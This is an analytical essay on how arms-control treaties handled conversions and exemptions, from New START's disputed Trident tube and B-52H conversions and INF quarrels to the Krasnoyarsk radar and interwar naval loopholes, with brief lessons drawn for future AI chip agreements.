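A test or training launcher still counted towards New START's limit of 800, but a launcher or bomber that its owner had converted could leave the total. Conversion was less drastic than destruction because the owner kept the submarine or aircraft and gave up only its nuclear role, in whole or in part. START I's negotiators agreed in advance on what an owner had to do to convert a weapon, while New START left much more of this to the owner. In 2018 Russia objected to how the United States had used that freedom.

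### START I's fixed procedures

Destruction under START I was meant to be easy to see from space. According to the treaty's conversion protocol, which the Federation of American Scientists keeps online, a bomber stopped counting when workers cut off its tail at a place that was obviously not a joint. They then had to separate the wings, cut the fuselage in two and leave the pieces in the open for 90 days.

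A submarine's launch tubes counted until workers had removed all the hatches and the casing around the tubes. The owner then had to cut out the section of the hull that held the tubes. The protocol had no procedure for disabling a single tube, so a navy that wanted fewer tubes had to give up all the tubes on a submarine.

Bombers were easier to remove from the count. To make one non-nuclear, the owner modified every weapons bay and external attachment that could carry nuclear weapons so that it no longer could. Converting an American cruise-missile bomber to conventional weapons normally cut its warhead count from ten to zero and removed it from the limit of 1,600, although it then fell under the separate cap of 75.

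Under Article III, paragraph 8, of the U.S. Department of State's treaty text, a bomber that lost its nuclear role kept its old status until the other side had finished inspecting it or the 20-day inspection period had run out. A bomber that gained long-range nuclear cruise missiles moved to the higher-counting category as soon as it left the workshop.

The owner did not need the other side's approval, and the other side could not delay the change by failing to inspect in time. Both governments had already accepted the conversion method, so inspectors only had to check that the owner had followed it. A bomber's conversion could be reversed by modifying its weapons bay again, so START I required non-nuclear bombers to be distinguishable from nuclear ones of the same type.

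### New START let the owner choose

The Congressional Research Service calls New START's conversion and elimination rules "far less demanding" than START I's. An owner had to make a launcher or bomber "incapable" of using nuclear weapons, and the other side had to be able to confirm this. The owner could use a method listed in the treaty's protocol or develop its own.

| Item | START I | New START |
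|---|---|---|
| Submarine launch tube | Cut the whole missile section out of the hull | Disable tubes one at a time, by a listed method or the owner's own |
| Bomber made non-nuclear | Modify all nuclear weapons bays and attachments | Use a listed method or the owner's own |
| Inspection of a converted bomber | New status after an inspection, or when the 20 days ran out | Aircraft grounded and open to inspection for 30 days |
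| Bomber destroyed | Cut off the tail, separate the wings and cut the fuselage in two | Cut off a wing or the tail, or cut the fuselage in two |

*New START ABA*, the US government's official commentary, says that if the other side doubted a new method, the two governments would discuss it in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which handled practical questions under the treaty. As part of those discussions, the owner might have to demonstrate the method with drawings and photographs or, if both sides agreed, on site. It could keep using the method in the meantime. The owner also had to hold a one-time exhibition of the first converted item of each type.

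According to Pavel Podvig, the analyst who runs the Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces website, New START lacked specific procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START I (*New START controversies*, 2018).

### How the United States got down to 800

In April 2014 American officials announced how they would meet the limit of 800 launchers and bombers. They had 886: 454 launchers for Minuteman III missiles, 336 submarine tubes and 96 bombers. The Moscow Times' *US Plans Balanced Cuts to Nuclear Launchers Under Treaty With Russia* (2014) reported that the Pentagon would disable four tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, or 56 in all. Air Force Global Strike Command's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion* reports that 30 operational B-52H bombers were due for conversion. These 86 conversions could account for the entire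 remaining reduction to 800.

The navy kept all 14 submarines by disabling individual tubes. Removing 56 tubes by START I's method would have meant cutting up three submarines with 24 tubes each.

A submarine ejects its missile with a burst of gas before the missile's engine lights. As Podvig understands it, the navy removed the gas generators from the 56 tubes and bolted the covers shut. New START's protocol also allowed other methods, such as making a tube too short or too narrow to hold the navy's smallest ballistic missile, and any one method was enough.

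On the B-52s, technicians removed a switch and a connection box needed to enable nuclear weapons, fitted a plate to keep the switch from being reinstalled, took out cable connectors and capped wires. The description comes from a Russian letter of complaint quoted in TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*.

### Russia's three complaints

The limits took effect on 5 February 2018. The United States declared 1,350 deployed warheads, 652 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *New START reductions completed* (2018). It was well below the first two limits and exactly at the third.

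Russia's foreign ministry acknowledged the declaration the same day, but said the United States had reached the limit partly by converting Trident tubes and B-52Hs in a way that Russia could not verify. In a later statement, the ministry put the numbers at 56 tubes and 41 bombers, according to a report reproduced by Derechos, a human rights website.

American figures match both. The 56 tubes are the ones announced in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* analyses US treaty data that list 41 converted B-52Hs. Of these, 30 were operational and the other 11 were probably retired airframes in storage.

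The third complaint concerned four training silos. Podvig found that number only in the Russian-language version of the ministry's later statement. English translations muddled the complaint. TASS, the Russian state news agency, reported that the United States had moved silos into the class of "silo training launchers", a legitimate category under New START. In the Russian version, the ministry objected that the United States had renamed such launchers "training silos", a category that does not appear in the treaty.

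If all these items had counted, the American total would have been:

800 + 56 + 41 + 4 = 901

That is 101 over the limit. The excess would have been in the overall total. The deployed total could have stayed at 652 because the disputed tubes held no missiles.

In February 2019 Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said that the converted tubes and bombers could carry 1,286 warheads in the worst case, according to the Samoa Observer's *Russian official*. In another interview, which Interfax reported, he spoke of up to 2,000. The lower number is close to what one gets from eight warheads for each tube, the number START I assigned to a Trident II missile, and 20 cruise missiles for each bomber:

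56 × 8 + 41 × 20 = 1,268

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, so the same forces would have added 489 warheads (448 for the missiles and 41 for the bombers), about a third of the limit of 1,550. The United States would also have needed 56 more missiles to fill the tubes.

### The American reply

Podvig reports the American position that New START did not expressly require conversion to be irreversible. Russia could use its inspections to check that the tubes stayed disabled while the treaty was in force. Podvig understood that the United States did not deny that the conversion could be reversed.

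Russia had raised its concerns before 2018, and they had led to a demonstration of the procedures, but the dispute continued. Ryabkov accused Washington of having "stonewalled" requests for a verifiable way to rule out reconversion, in the words of MPR News' *Russian official* (2019). In a letter to American lawmakers, Russia claimed that it had been unable to confirm the tube conversions since 2015, according to *Russia Claims US Violating Treaty Over 'Unverified' B-52 Bombers, Missiles* (2019).

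Podvig writes that in 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement agreeing to disagree, but they never issued it. He also points out that the commission could not easily end the argument because New START entitled Russia to a demonstration but did not require the demonstration to convince Russia.

On the training silos, the United States argued that the treaty counted only "full-scale" launchers. These four were replicas that could not launch a missile. Podvig largely agreed, but thought the Americans should explain why silos they had declared as training launchers under START I no longer qualified. He expected verification to be easy, because F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming, which had two of the silos, had once offered a public tour of one.

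That may be too optimistic. American officials had written in their own commentary on START I that even very intrusive inspections could not verify whether a training silo could launch a missile. Russia could fairly have asked what had changed. But only four silos were at stake, so this was by far the least important of the three complaints.

The two countries extended New START in 2021 without publicly settling the dispute. When the treaty expired in February 2026, the *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) still called the implementation of certain aspects of it unsatisfactory.

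### Must conversion be irreversible?

Russia bases its case on the word "incapable" and on its right to confirm the result. A tube that a shipyard can put back into service is arguably an empty launcher, and empty launchers counted towards the 800. Podvig at first thought Russia was probably right, and suggested that the navy pour concrete into the tubes. He became less sure after a reader pointed him to the protocol's list of procedures, which allowed an owner to remove a gas generator instead.

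That list is the best textual evidence for the American side. The official commentary also treats conversion and elimination differently. It describes an eliminated weapon as inoperable, so that its owner can no longer use it as a strategic weapon. It requires only that a converted weapon be incapable of using nuclear weapons and that the other side be able to confirm this. If conversion also had to be permanent, converting a submarine tube would differ little from eliminating it.

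The B-1B bomber shows why permanence is a poor standard for aircraft. An owner could rewire any large bomber that still flies for nuclear weapons, so a strict rule would count every B-1B until someone cut it up. New START instead required only the one-time exhibition. The United States had already moved all its B-1Bs to conventional use, so Russia did not have to work out which ones were nuclear. Any B-1B with nuclear equipment would have been evidence of a violation.

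The B-52H is a harder case, because nuclear and non-nuclear aircraft of the same type served side by side. TWZ notes that the nuclear-capable ones have two prominent antennas on the rear fuselage. These help an observer count the declared nuclear aircraft, but the lack of antennas doesn't prove that the others are non-nuclear, so someone still has to check the wiring inside them.

A change to a submarine tube can be made permanent. Cutting up the hull under START I achieved this, and New START's option of a shorter or narrower tube would have come close at a lower cost. Bolted covers and removed gas generators are not permanent changes, and they pass the weaker test only while inspectors can visit. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, according to PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. President Putin suspended Russia's participation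 in 2023, saying that Russia could not allow American inspections. The United States stopped sending treaty data and notifications that year in response to Russia's failure to provide its own data, according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).

The 56 tubes therefore stayed out of the count for more than five years after the end of the inspections meant to justify excluding them. Russia was largely responsible for the lack of inspections after 2023, and there is no public evidence that the United States reopened any tubes while the treaty was in force. Even so, the United States had based its argument on the assumption that inspections would last as long as the limits did.

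The most important practical question is whether the other side would notice a reconversion before it was finished. In 2024 an Air Force official called restoring the converted B-52s' nuclear role "relatively easy", and Defense News' *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $45 million* (2024) reported that the work would start in 2026 and finish by 2029. For 30 aircraft, that averages about $1.5 million and a little over a month each. Regular inspections would probably catch a programme at that pace, though the Air Force might work faster in a crisis.

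The evidence on the tubes is less clear. Five days after the treaty expired, Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reported that the navy had begun putting more missiles on some submarines. If those missiles went into reopened tubes, either reconversion was quick or the navy had prepared for it. But *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard, 2026), written by a US Navy officer and published that October, still gives 20 operational tubes per submarine.

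An AI agreement would face the same choice if it exempted chips their makers had deliberately slowed down. An owner may be able to reload the original software in minutes, too quickly for an inspector to notice, but cannot easily repair a circuit cut at the factory.

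## Were target missiles and armed drones banned under the INF Treaty?

Under the INF Treaty, Russia complained about American armed drones and the rockets that the United States fired as targets in missile-defence tests. The United States said that these had never counted under the treaty, whereas the weapons in the New START dispute had once counted. The complaint about targets was weak. The complaint about drones was stronger than American officials acknowledged, although the United States probably had the better reading of the treaty. The treaty collapsed over a Russian cruise missile, not over either of these complaints. According to US intelligence, Russia used one of the treaty's own exemptions to disguise its testing of that missile.

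### What the treaty banned

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whether nuclear or conventional, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

Article II of the treaty, in the text published by the Reagan Library (1987), defines a ballistic missile as one that follows a ballistic path, like a thrown ball, for most of its flight. It defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays in the air by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The treaty banned either kind only if it was ground-launched, had a range within the treaty's limits and was a "weapon-delivery vehicle". Testing or deploying a single missile to deliver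 weapons made every missile of that type a weapon-delivery vehicle, as in START I.

The treaty defined a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel, even if its test flights were shorter. It defined a new ballistic missile's range as the longest distance it had flown in a test, so its owner had some control over the figure. In 1988 the chief American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, told senators that a single test beyond 5,500 km would take a ballistic missile out of the treaty, even if every later test was shorter. The State Department then added that this might not hold if the missile had a different configuration on the long flight, such as fewer warheads.

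Russia later flew its RS-26 missile about 5,800 km in one successful test and about 2,050 km in two others. The United States did not call this a violation. New START still limited the RS-26, because that treaty counted missiles with a range above 5,500 km as ICBMs.

Article VII contained three exemptions:

| Paragraph | What it exempted | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ballistic missiles for interception | Developed and tested "solely" to counter objects not on the Earth's surface |
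| 11 | Land test launches of missiles meant for ships, submarines or aircraft | A fixed launcher at a test site, used only for tests and distinguishable from launchers of banned missiles |
| 12 | Booster rockets for research | Existing types of stage, none from a listed banned missile; used only to test something other than the booster; no more than 35 launchers a side, all fixed, above ground and at declared sites |

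START I later included nearly the same interceptor clause. The booster clause limited the exemption by purpose and by several properties the other side could observe. It also barred new types of booster stage, so a country could not use the exemption to develop a better motor for a banned missile. Inspectors had no right to visit the research launch sites, but each side had to give at least ten days' notice of a launch.

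The treaty's drafters were stricter about another exemption. Article VI let each side make a permitted missile with one stage that looked like a banned missile's stage, as long as the two were not interchangeable. The Soviet Union needed this for the SS-25, whose first stage resembled that of the banned SS-20. Thomas Moore, a former arms control specialist on the Senate's staff, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Russia Claims U.S. INF Violations* (2014) that this exception made continuous monitoring at a factory necessary. The difference in treatment makes sense because a factory could make hundreds of lookalike missiles, whereas satellites could watch 35 launchers in the open.

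### Targets made from old ICBMs

A good target for a missile-defence test flies like the missile the defence is supposed to stop. In the 1990s the United States built such a target, called Hera, from the second and third stages of the Minuteman II, an ICBM it was retiring. Gennady Khromov, who took part in the INF negotiations, argued against it in armscontrol.ru's *The Use of "Hera" Missile Violates the INF Treaty* (2000).

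Khromov first points out that Hera, which weighed about 10.8 tonnes at launch, could fly about 1,000 km, a range the treaty banned. The United States did not need to dispute this, because the booster clause covers rockets that "might otherwise be considered" banned missiles and so is meant for boosters with a banned range.

Khromov also argues that Hera was made of missile parts. Its stages came from the Minuteman II, a nuclear missile, and some sources told him that its guidance components came from Pershing missiles, which the treaty had required the United States to destroy. But the clause excluded only stages from the intermediate-range and shorter-range missiles listed in Article III, and the Minuteman II was not one of them. The Congressional Research Service points out that the treaty also let each side remove the guidance sets from its missiles before destroying the missiles, and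 reuse those sets.

Russia might have argued that Hera was a weapon-delivery vehicle because the Minuteman II had been one. That argument would work only if the two missiles were the same type, but Hera lacked the Minuteman's large first stage. START I's rule for counting missiles by their first stage also suggests that they were different types. The United States had never put a warhead on one of these targets.

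Finally, Khromov argued that a target that behaves like an intermediate-range missile, as Hera did, is an intermediate-range missile. Building and firing it also gives a country practice with a weapon it has promised not to have. The booster clause allowed launches only "to test objects other than the booster systems themselves", and Khromov took "objects" to mean payloads that a booster carries into the upper atmosphere or space. On that reading, the clause did not cover missile-defence tests, because the interceptor being tested is fired at the booster rather than carried by it.

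The United States replied that the interceptor was what was being tested. A State Department fact sheet, reproduced in Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017), says the launches were for missile defence research, not for developing the targets. It adds that the United States met the other conditions and sent Russia notices and documents.

The American reading fits the words better because nothing in the clause requires the object to travel on the booster. Khromov's account carries some weight because he was at the negotiations, but he was writing 13 years later, and the drafters could easily have written "payloads" if they had meant that. The worry about practice is reasonable, but the two sides had accepted some practice when they allowed research boosters.

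Horlohe (2015), in *The Mysterious Case of the Russian INF Treaty Violation*, concluded that the complaint about targets did not pass scrutiny. Moore also rejected it, arguing partly that Russia had accepted target launches when New START exempted some converted silos in California from a ban on switching silos between offence and defence. That exemption was for silos converted to hold interceptors, so it is weak evidence that Russia accepted target launches.

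The military risk was small too, even though the 35 permitted launchers equalled about a third of the 108 Pershing II missiles that NATO had planned to deploy, and the clause did not cap the number of boosters. A rocket with a range of 1,000 km could not reach Russia from the continental United States, and moving the launchers to Europe would have broken the rule on declared sites. The same allowance would have been more worrying at a Russian test site within range of a NATO country.

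### Was a drone a cruise missile?

The Reaper, one of the main American armed drones, has no crew aboard, flies on wings under its own engine power, and carries missiles and bombs. It takes off from the ground and can fly more than 500 km. Russia argued that this made it a ground-launched cruise missile, and it does fit the treaty's definition when read literally.

The United States answered that "missile" in the treaty meant a one-way system. A cruise missile is one-way because it destroys itself when it delivers its warhead. An armed drone releases its weapons and flies home, so on this view the treaty did not restrict "two-way, reusable" armed drones. The fact sheet named five that the United States operated: the Hunter, Shadow, Predator, Gray Eagle and Reaper.

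Other American arguments were weaker. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a drone may not be "unmanned" because a pilot on the ground controls it. But "unmanned" ordinarily means that nobody is aboard, and Americans usually called these aircraft "unmanned aerial vehicles". It also notes that a cruise missile leaves a separate launcher behind, whereas a drone takes off by itself. This is true of the Reaper, which uses a runway, but the Army launches the Shadow from a catapult on a trailer.

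Moore argued that Russia had offered no proof that anyone had tested or deployed a drone to deliver weapons. This argument is hard to accept because by 2014 the United States had been firing missiles from drones in combat for more than a decade.

So the American case depends on reusability, but the treaty doesn't specify whether a cruise missile can be reusable. The best textual support for the American case is the range rule, which measures a cruise missile's flight until its fuel runs out, "from the point of launch to the point of impact", an odd description of an aircraft that normally lands. On the other side, the treaty defines a ballistic missile as a kind of "missile" but a cruise missile as a kind of "vehicle", which is a strangely broad word if the drafters meant to cover only things that fly one way.

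The treaty's negotiators probably did not consider armed drones. In 1987 drones were mostly used to take photographs or as gunnery targets, and the United States did not fire a missile from a Predator until 2001. A broad definition was also useful at the time because it stopped either side from keeping a cruise missile by renaming it. Its drawback became clear only when somebody built a new kind of aircraft that fit the definition. An AI agreement that defines a "gaming card" or an "inference chip" by the products on sale when it is signed could have the same problem much sooner, because chip makers release new designs every year or two.

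American export policy shows that the line between drones and missiles was not obvious. In 1987, the year of the INF Treaty, the United States and several allies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement to limit the spread of missiles. The Washington Institute (2025) notes that the United States also applied it to some drones, which kept the country from selling its most advanced models to many partners. The United States was still revising that interpretation in September 2025. This makes Russia's reading less far-fetched but does not prove it right, because a government can use different definitions in different agreements.

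Horlohe dismissed the complaint about drones in the same sentence as the one about targets, which seems too quick. The booster clause gave the United States a written exemption for targets, but no clause exempted drones, so the United States had to base an exemption for them on the meaning of a word.

Russia's conduct weakened its case. According to the fact sheet, Russian firms had worked on armed drones for years, apparently with government support. Under Russia's own reading of the treaty, any of those drones with a range the treaty covered would also have been illegal.

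Under the American reading, a one-way attack drone, which crashes into its target, would still have been a banned cruise missile if it took off from the ground and could fly at least 500 km. But an operator can also choose to sacrifice a reusable drone on a one-way flight. The two sides could have agreed on a test for inspectors, such as whether an aircraft had working landing equipment, but they never did.

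### How Russia may have used the test exemption

In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. The two governments disagreed about the facts of this charge. When Russia complained about Hera target missiles and Reaper drones, both agreed that the United States was flying them but disagreed about whether the treaty banned them.

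In November 2018, Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, said Russia had first flown the 9M729 missile well over 500 km from a fixed launcher. Paragraph 11 of Article VII allowed such a test if the missile was meant for a ship or an aircraft. Coats said Russia then flew the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile launcher, which would have been legal for a short-range missile. Each flight looked permissible by itself, but together they gave Russia an intermediate-range missile that it could fire from a truck.

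If Coats was right, the short flights were enough to break the treaty. A cruise missile's range depended on its fuel, so stopping it early did not make it a short-range missile.

The exemption also made the violation slow to detect. Rose Gottemoeller, the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in 2015 that the United States had known since 2008 that Russia was testing a cruise missile. At first, the United States could not tell whether the missile was for use at sea, in the air or on land. The Obama administration began telling members of Congress about its concerns in late 2011 and raised them with Russia in 2013. Paragraph 11 required a distinguishable launcher but did not require the owner to declare which ship or aircraft the missile was for.

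Russia denied the charge. After the United States published the missile's name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged that the 9M729 existed but said that it had flown less than 480 km in a test at its maximum range. In January 2019 Russia showed the missile's canister to foreign military attachés and said the missile was slightly longer than a permitted one because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American officials replied that no one could tell from the canister how far the missile would fly.

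The United States never published its full evidence, and some independent analysts were cautious at first. Horlohe favoured Pavel Podvig's suggestion that Russia had tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher, perhaps for convenience. That would have been a technical breach rather than a plan to deploy a banned weapon. Gottemoeller rejected this explanation in 2015, and it became harder to defend after Russia reportedly deployed the missile in December 2016. NATO's foreign ministers endorsed the American finding two years later. In October 2025 Ukraine's foreign minister said Russia had been firing the 9M729 at his country, according to The Moscow Times (2025).

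Inspections under the INF Treaty might have helped, but they had ended in May 2001, ten years after the two sides finished destroying their missiles. The exemptions had no end date, so for the treaty's last 18 years each side could keep using them, while the other had only satellites, intelligence and notices to check how it did so.

### The Special Verification Commission and the end of the treaty

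The treaty set up the Special Verification Commission to settle disputes like these. Either side could call a meeting to resolve a compliance question or agree on measures to make the treaty work better. According to the American fact sheet, Russia raised the target missiles in about 1999 and armed drones by 2002. The United States says it answered both complaints in detail in the commission.

The answers did not settle whether an "object" under test had to be aboard the booster, or whether a reusable aircraft could be a cruise missile. The INF Treaty's commission could have settled both questions with written rulings, as START I's commission had done for awkward cases such as the Russian space rocket with a canister in two parts, but it stopped meeting. The Congressional Research Service dates its last session before the 9M729 dispute to 2000, while Horlohe, citing a State Department report,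 gives October 2003.

The Commission did not meet again until November 2016, when the United States summoned Russia to discuss the cruise missile. It met again in December 2017. According to VOA, these were two of six meetings of technical experts that the United States convened on the issue from 2014. Neither session resolved the American accusation or the Russian ones.

Russia had complained privately for years, but it pressed its complaints in public after the American accusation of 2014. By then it had added a third complaint, about missile-defence bases in Romania and Poland. The interceptors there were exempt under paragraph 3, but Russia objected to their launcher, the Mk-41, which American warships also use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles.

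The United States said the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk and had never launched a banned missile. Horlohe thought this complaint had more merit than the other two. The Congressional Research Service sided with the United States on the treaty's definitions but saw why Russia might be hard to convince. Earlier agreements had required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes, but the INF Treaty required none here.

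The complaints about targets and drones seem to have mattered little in the final talks. In May 2018 a Russian defence ministry official still listed combat drones among the American violations (The Moscow Times, 2018). But when the two sides met in Geneva in January 2019, Russia reportedly offered to display the 9M729 in return for a demonstration that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Press accounts of the offer mention neither targets nor drones. The United States rejected the offer and insisted that Russia destroy the missile, its launchers and supporting equipment.

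President Trump had already announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited the Russian missile and China, which had never joined the treaty and was building up its own intermediate-range forces. On 1 February 2019 the United States announced that it would suspend its obligations the next day, and Russia announced its own suspension on 2 February. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019, after which neither country needed an exemption to fly a target missile or an armed drone.

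## How have exemptions become loopholes?

A loophole lets a country do what the drafters of a limit wanted to prevent. Using one may break the treaty, for instance if a country lies about what an exempt item is for, or it may be lawful because the drafters exempted too much. Russia's use of the INF Treaty's test exemption is hard to judge because much of the American evidence is still secret. The evidence about a Soviet radar in Siberia is much clearer, because the Soviet government eventually admitted that it broke the ABM Treaty.

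### The Krasnoyarsk radar

A radar that detects incoming warheads may also help guide interceptors towards them. Large radars take years to build, so the ABM Treaty restricted them in order to stop either side from laying the groundwork for a nationwide missile defence. Article VI allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. A radar there is less useful for guiding interceptors because it is exposed to attack and warheads soon fly past it.

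The exemption was in Statement F of the *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) that accompanied the treaty. The statement covered phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically. It banned new ones whose average power in watts multiplied by their antenna area in square metres exceeded three million, unless another article allowed them. It exempted radars of any size "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" or for checking compliance with arms agreements.

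The limit was based on a measurable property, but the exemption depended on the radar's purpose. The same radar can often track both satellites and warheads, since both travel through space. The first Soviet early-warning radars were modified versions of satellite-tracking radars, according to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002).

In September 1979 the Soviet government approved several more early-warning radars, including one at Yeniseysk, near Krasnoyarsk. It was a Daryal radar, with a transmitter measuring 30 by 40 metres. An antenna that size reaches the treaty's limit at an average power of 2.5 kilowatts, about what an electric kettle uses. The radar was meant to close a gap in the north-east, where American submarines could fire from the Pacific. The defence ministry reportedly rejected two sites that would have complied with the treaty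 because they cost more. Podvig writes that Moscow hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the installation as a space-surveillance radar.

An American satellite detected the radar in July 1983, after several years of construction. Cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed the discovery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The warning signs were then plain, because the radar stood far inland, faced north-east across Siberia and was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala.

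Some American experts still doubted that anyone could prove a violation. In 1984 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) called the dispute a question of how to interpret Soviet intent. But President Reagan's report to Congress of March 1987, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, based its finding on the radar's siting, orientation and capability, which the US government could assess without knowing what Soviet planners were thinking. The report also pointed out that the radar closed the last gap in Soviet coverage. A month later Jane's Defence Weekly published a commercial satellite photograph of the site, so people without spy satellites could see it too (Los Angeles Times, 1987).

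Soviet officials had privately reached the same conclusion. In an internal note from December 1986, Katayev (1986), an arms control adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that the radar contradicted Article VI because its antenna faced inward. He added that the Americans had repeatedly been told the radar was for monitoring space.

Moscow then tried to get something in return for giving the radar up. *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a paper that six senior officials signed in November 1987, suggested mothballing it if the United States did the same with its radars in Greenland and Britain. As a last resort, the paper suggested dismantling the equipment if both sides promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. The complaint about the American radars had some force, since the United States called them modernised versions of old radars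 although they were new phased arrays, but the Krasnoyarsk radar was still illegal.

Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze also offered to turn the site into an international space centre, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The United States refused all of this. It said in its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) that it could not conclude START while the radar existed and that even halting construction completely would not be enough.

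In October 1989, more than six years after the discovery, Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. The Soviet Union demolished it before it ever worked. Moscow had defended the radar for years, although it held up a treaty Moscow wanted and its military value would probably have been modest. Podvig notes that the only American missiles able to exploit the gap were submarine missiles, which were unlikely to be used in a surprise first strike because they could not destroy hardened targets.

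### The training ship Hiei

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 required Britain, the United States and Japan to dispose of nine battleships between them, but let each country keep one of the nine for training. Japan chose Hiei, a fast ship with eight 14-inch guns in four turrets.

The exemption required physical changes to the ship as well as the label "training". The owner had to remove the conning tower, most of the side armour, the torpedo tubes, all but three of the gun turrets, and enough boilers to limit the ship to 18 knots. At that speed Hiei, which had originally reached 27.5 knots, could not have kept up with a battle fleet.

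A good shipyard could reverse all of these changes because the hull was intact. The treaty expired at the end of 1936, and by January 1940 the Japanese navy had rebuilt Hiei with all eight guns, new engines and a top speed of almost 30 knots. The ship escorted the aircraft carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor and sank off Guadalcanal in November 1942.

The rebuilding was mostly lawful, because nearly all of it took place after the limit had lapsed. Some accounts date its start to November 1936, which would make the first few weeks a violation. Once the limit had lapsed, nobody had to expose the conversion and no treaty body could object to it.

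Outsiders still had good reason to expect the rebuilding. Japan had been modernising Hiei's three sister ships since 1933, and Hiei would complete the squadron. In December 1934 Japan also gave formal notice that it would leave the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the other agreement limiting its battleships. The rebuilding took about three years, and a conversion that takes that long to reverse gives rivals time to respond. The disputed conversions under New START may have been much quicker to undo.

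### Ships built to fit the rules

The Washington treaty capped the total tonnage of battleships, but a warship was exempt from that cap if it displaced no more than 10,000 tons and carried no gun larger than eight inches. Navies responded by building cruisers as close to both limits as they could. Britain's HMS London, laid down in 1926, displaced 9,750 tons and had eight 8-inch guns. It displaced 13,315 tons with a full load, but the treaty limit excluded the weight of fuel.

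The cruiser HMS London and dozens of similar ships complied with the Washington treaty, which did not limit how many cruisers a navy could build. Navies therefore shifted their competition from battleships to cruisers, and the London treaty had to cap cruisers too.

The Washington treaty also capped aircraft carriers but exempted those of 10,000 tons or less. Japan designed a carrier of about 8,000 tons, Ryujo, to fit the exemption. The London treaty abolished that exemption in 1930, while Ryujo was under construction. By then the navy wanted a second hangar, and adding it to the small hull left the ship top-heavy.

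The London treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan crowded heavy guns and torpedoes onto torpedo boats just under that limit. One of them, Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing about 100 of its crew. Designing to a threshold can produce a worse product, but navies did it anyway, and chip makers have likewise designed around American export limits.

The London treaty's exemption for support ships was more carefully defined. They had to meet conditions that included a top speed of no more than 20 knots, no torpedoes and no equipment for landing aircraft. Japan nevertheless planned two submarine supply ships so that it could later convert them into aircraft carriers, and they entered service as the Zuiho and Shoho between 1940 and early 1942. This appears to have been lawful, because the conditions applied to ships as built and did not restrict later conversion.

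Japan's conversion of two ocean liners into the carriers Junyo and Hiyo in 1942 is an example of planning for war, not of a treaty loophole, though historians often mention it alongside loophole cases. The navy had paid 60 per cent of the liners' cost in return for a design that suited conversion. The Washington treaty had banned preparing merchant ships for conversion into warships, apart from strengthening their decks for guns of up to six inches, but it expired more than two years before the builders laid down the liners in 1939.

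Some navies violated the treaties by lying about tonnage. Italy declared its cruiser Gorizia at 10,000 tons, but when the ship put in at Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion in 1936, British dockyard staff found that it was well over the limit. Japan declared its Mogami-class cruisers at 8,500 tons, though each had fifteen guns and a planned speed above 35 knots. Foreign designers could work out, without seeing inside the ships, that this was too much for the declared tonnage. After the treaties expired, Japan replaced the cruisers' 6.1-inch guns with 8-inch ones.

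### Army units moved to the navy

The *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1990), or CFE Treaty, limited tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Article III counted every such item in the area, with seven exceptions. It exempted items that were in production, used for research, held in museums, awaiting disposal, awaiting export or in transit for no more than seven days. It also exempted certain vehicles and helicopters held by internal security forces.

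The treaty's exceptions did not mention the navy, but the mandate for the negotiations had excluded naval forces. Soviet officials argued that this exclusion covered any equipment assigned to the navy, even tanks on land. Before the signing, the Soviet high command transferred three army divisions to naval forces and set up a new coastal defence arm with 813 tanks.

The other signatories found out as soon as the parties exchanged data at the signing in November 1990. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements* says that the Soviet figures left out more than 6,000 items. The Soviet Union corrected some of them in February 1991 but still left out almost 5,500, nearly all of them in three forces:

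| Force | Tanks | Armoured vehicles | Artillery | Status after June 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 | Capped, and offset by cuts elsewhere |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 | Capped, and offset by cuts elsewhere |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | Exempt, but capped |

Diplomats could spot the warning signs by comparing the new figures with those the Soviet Union had given earlier in the talks, and a new naval force with hundreds of tanks was easy to notice.

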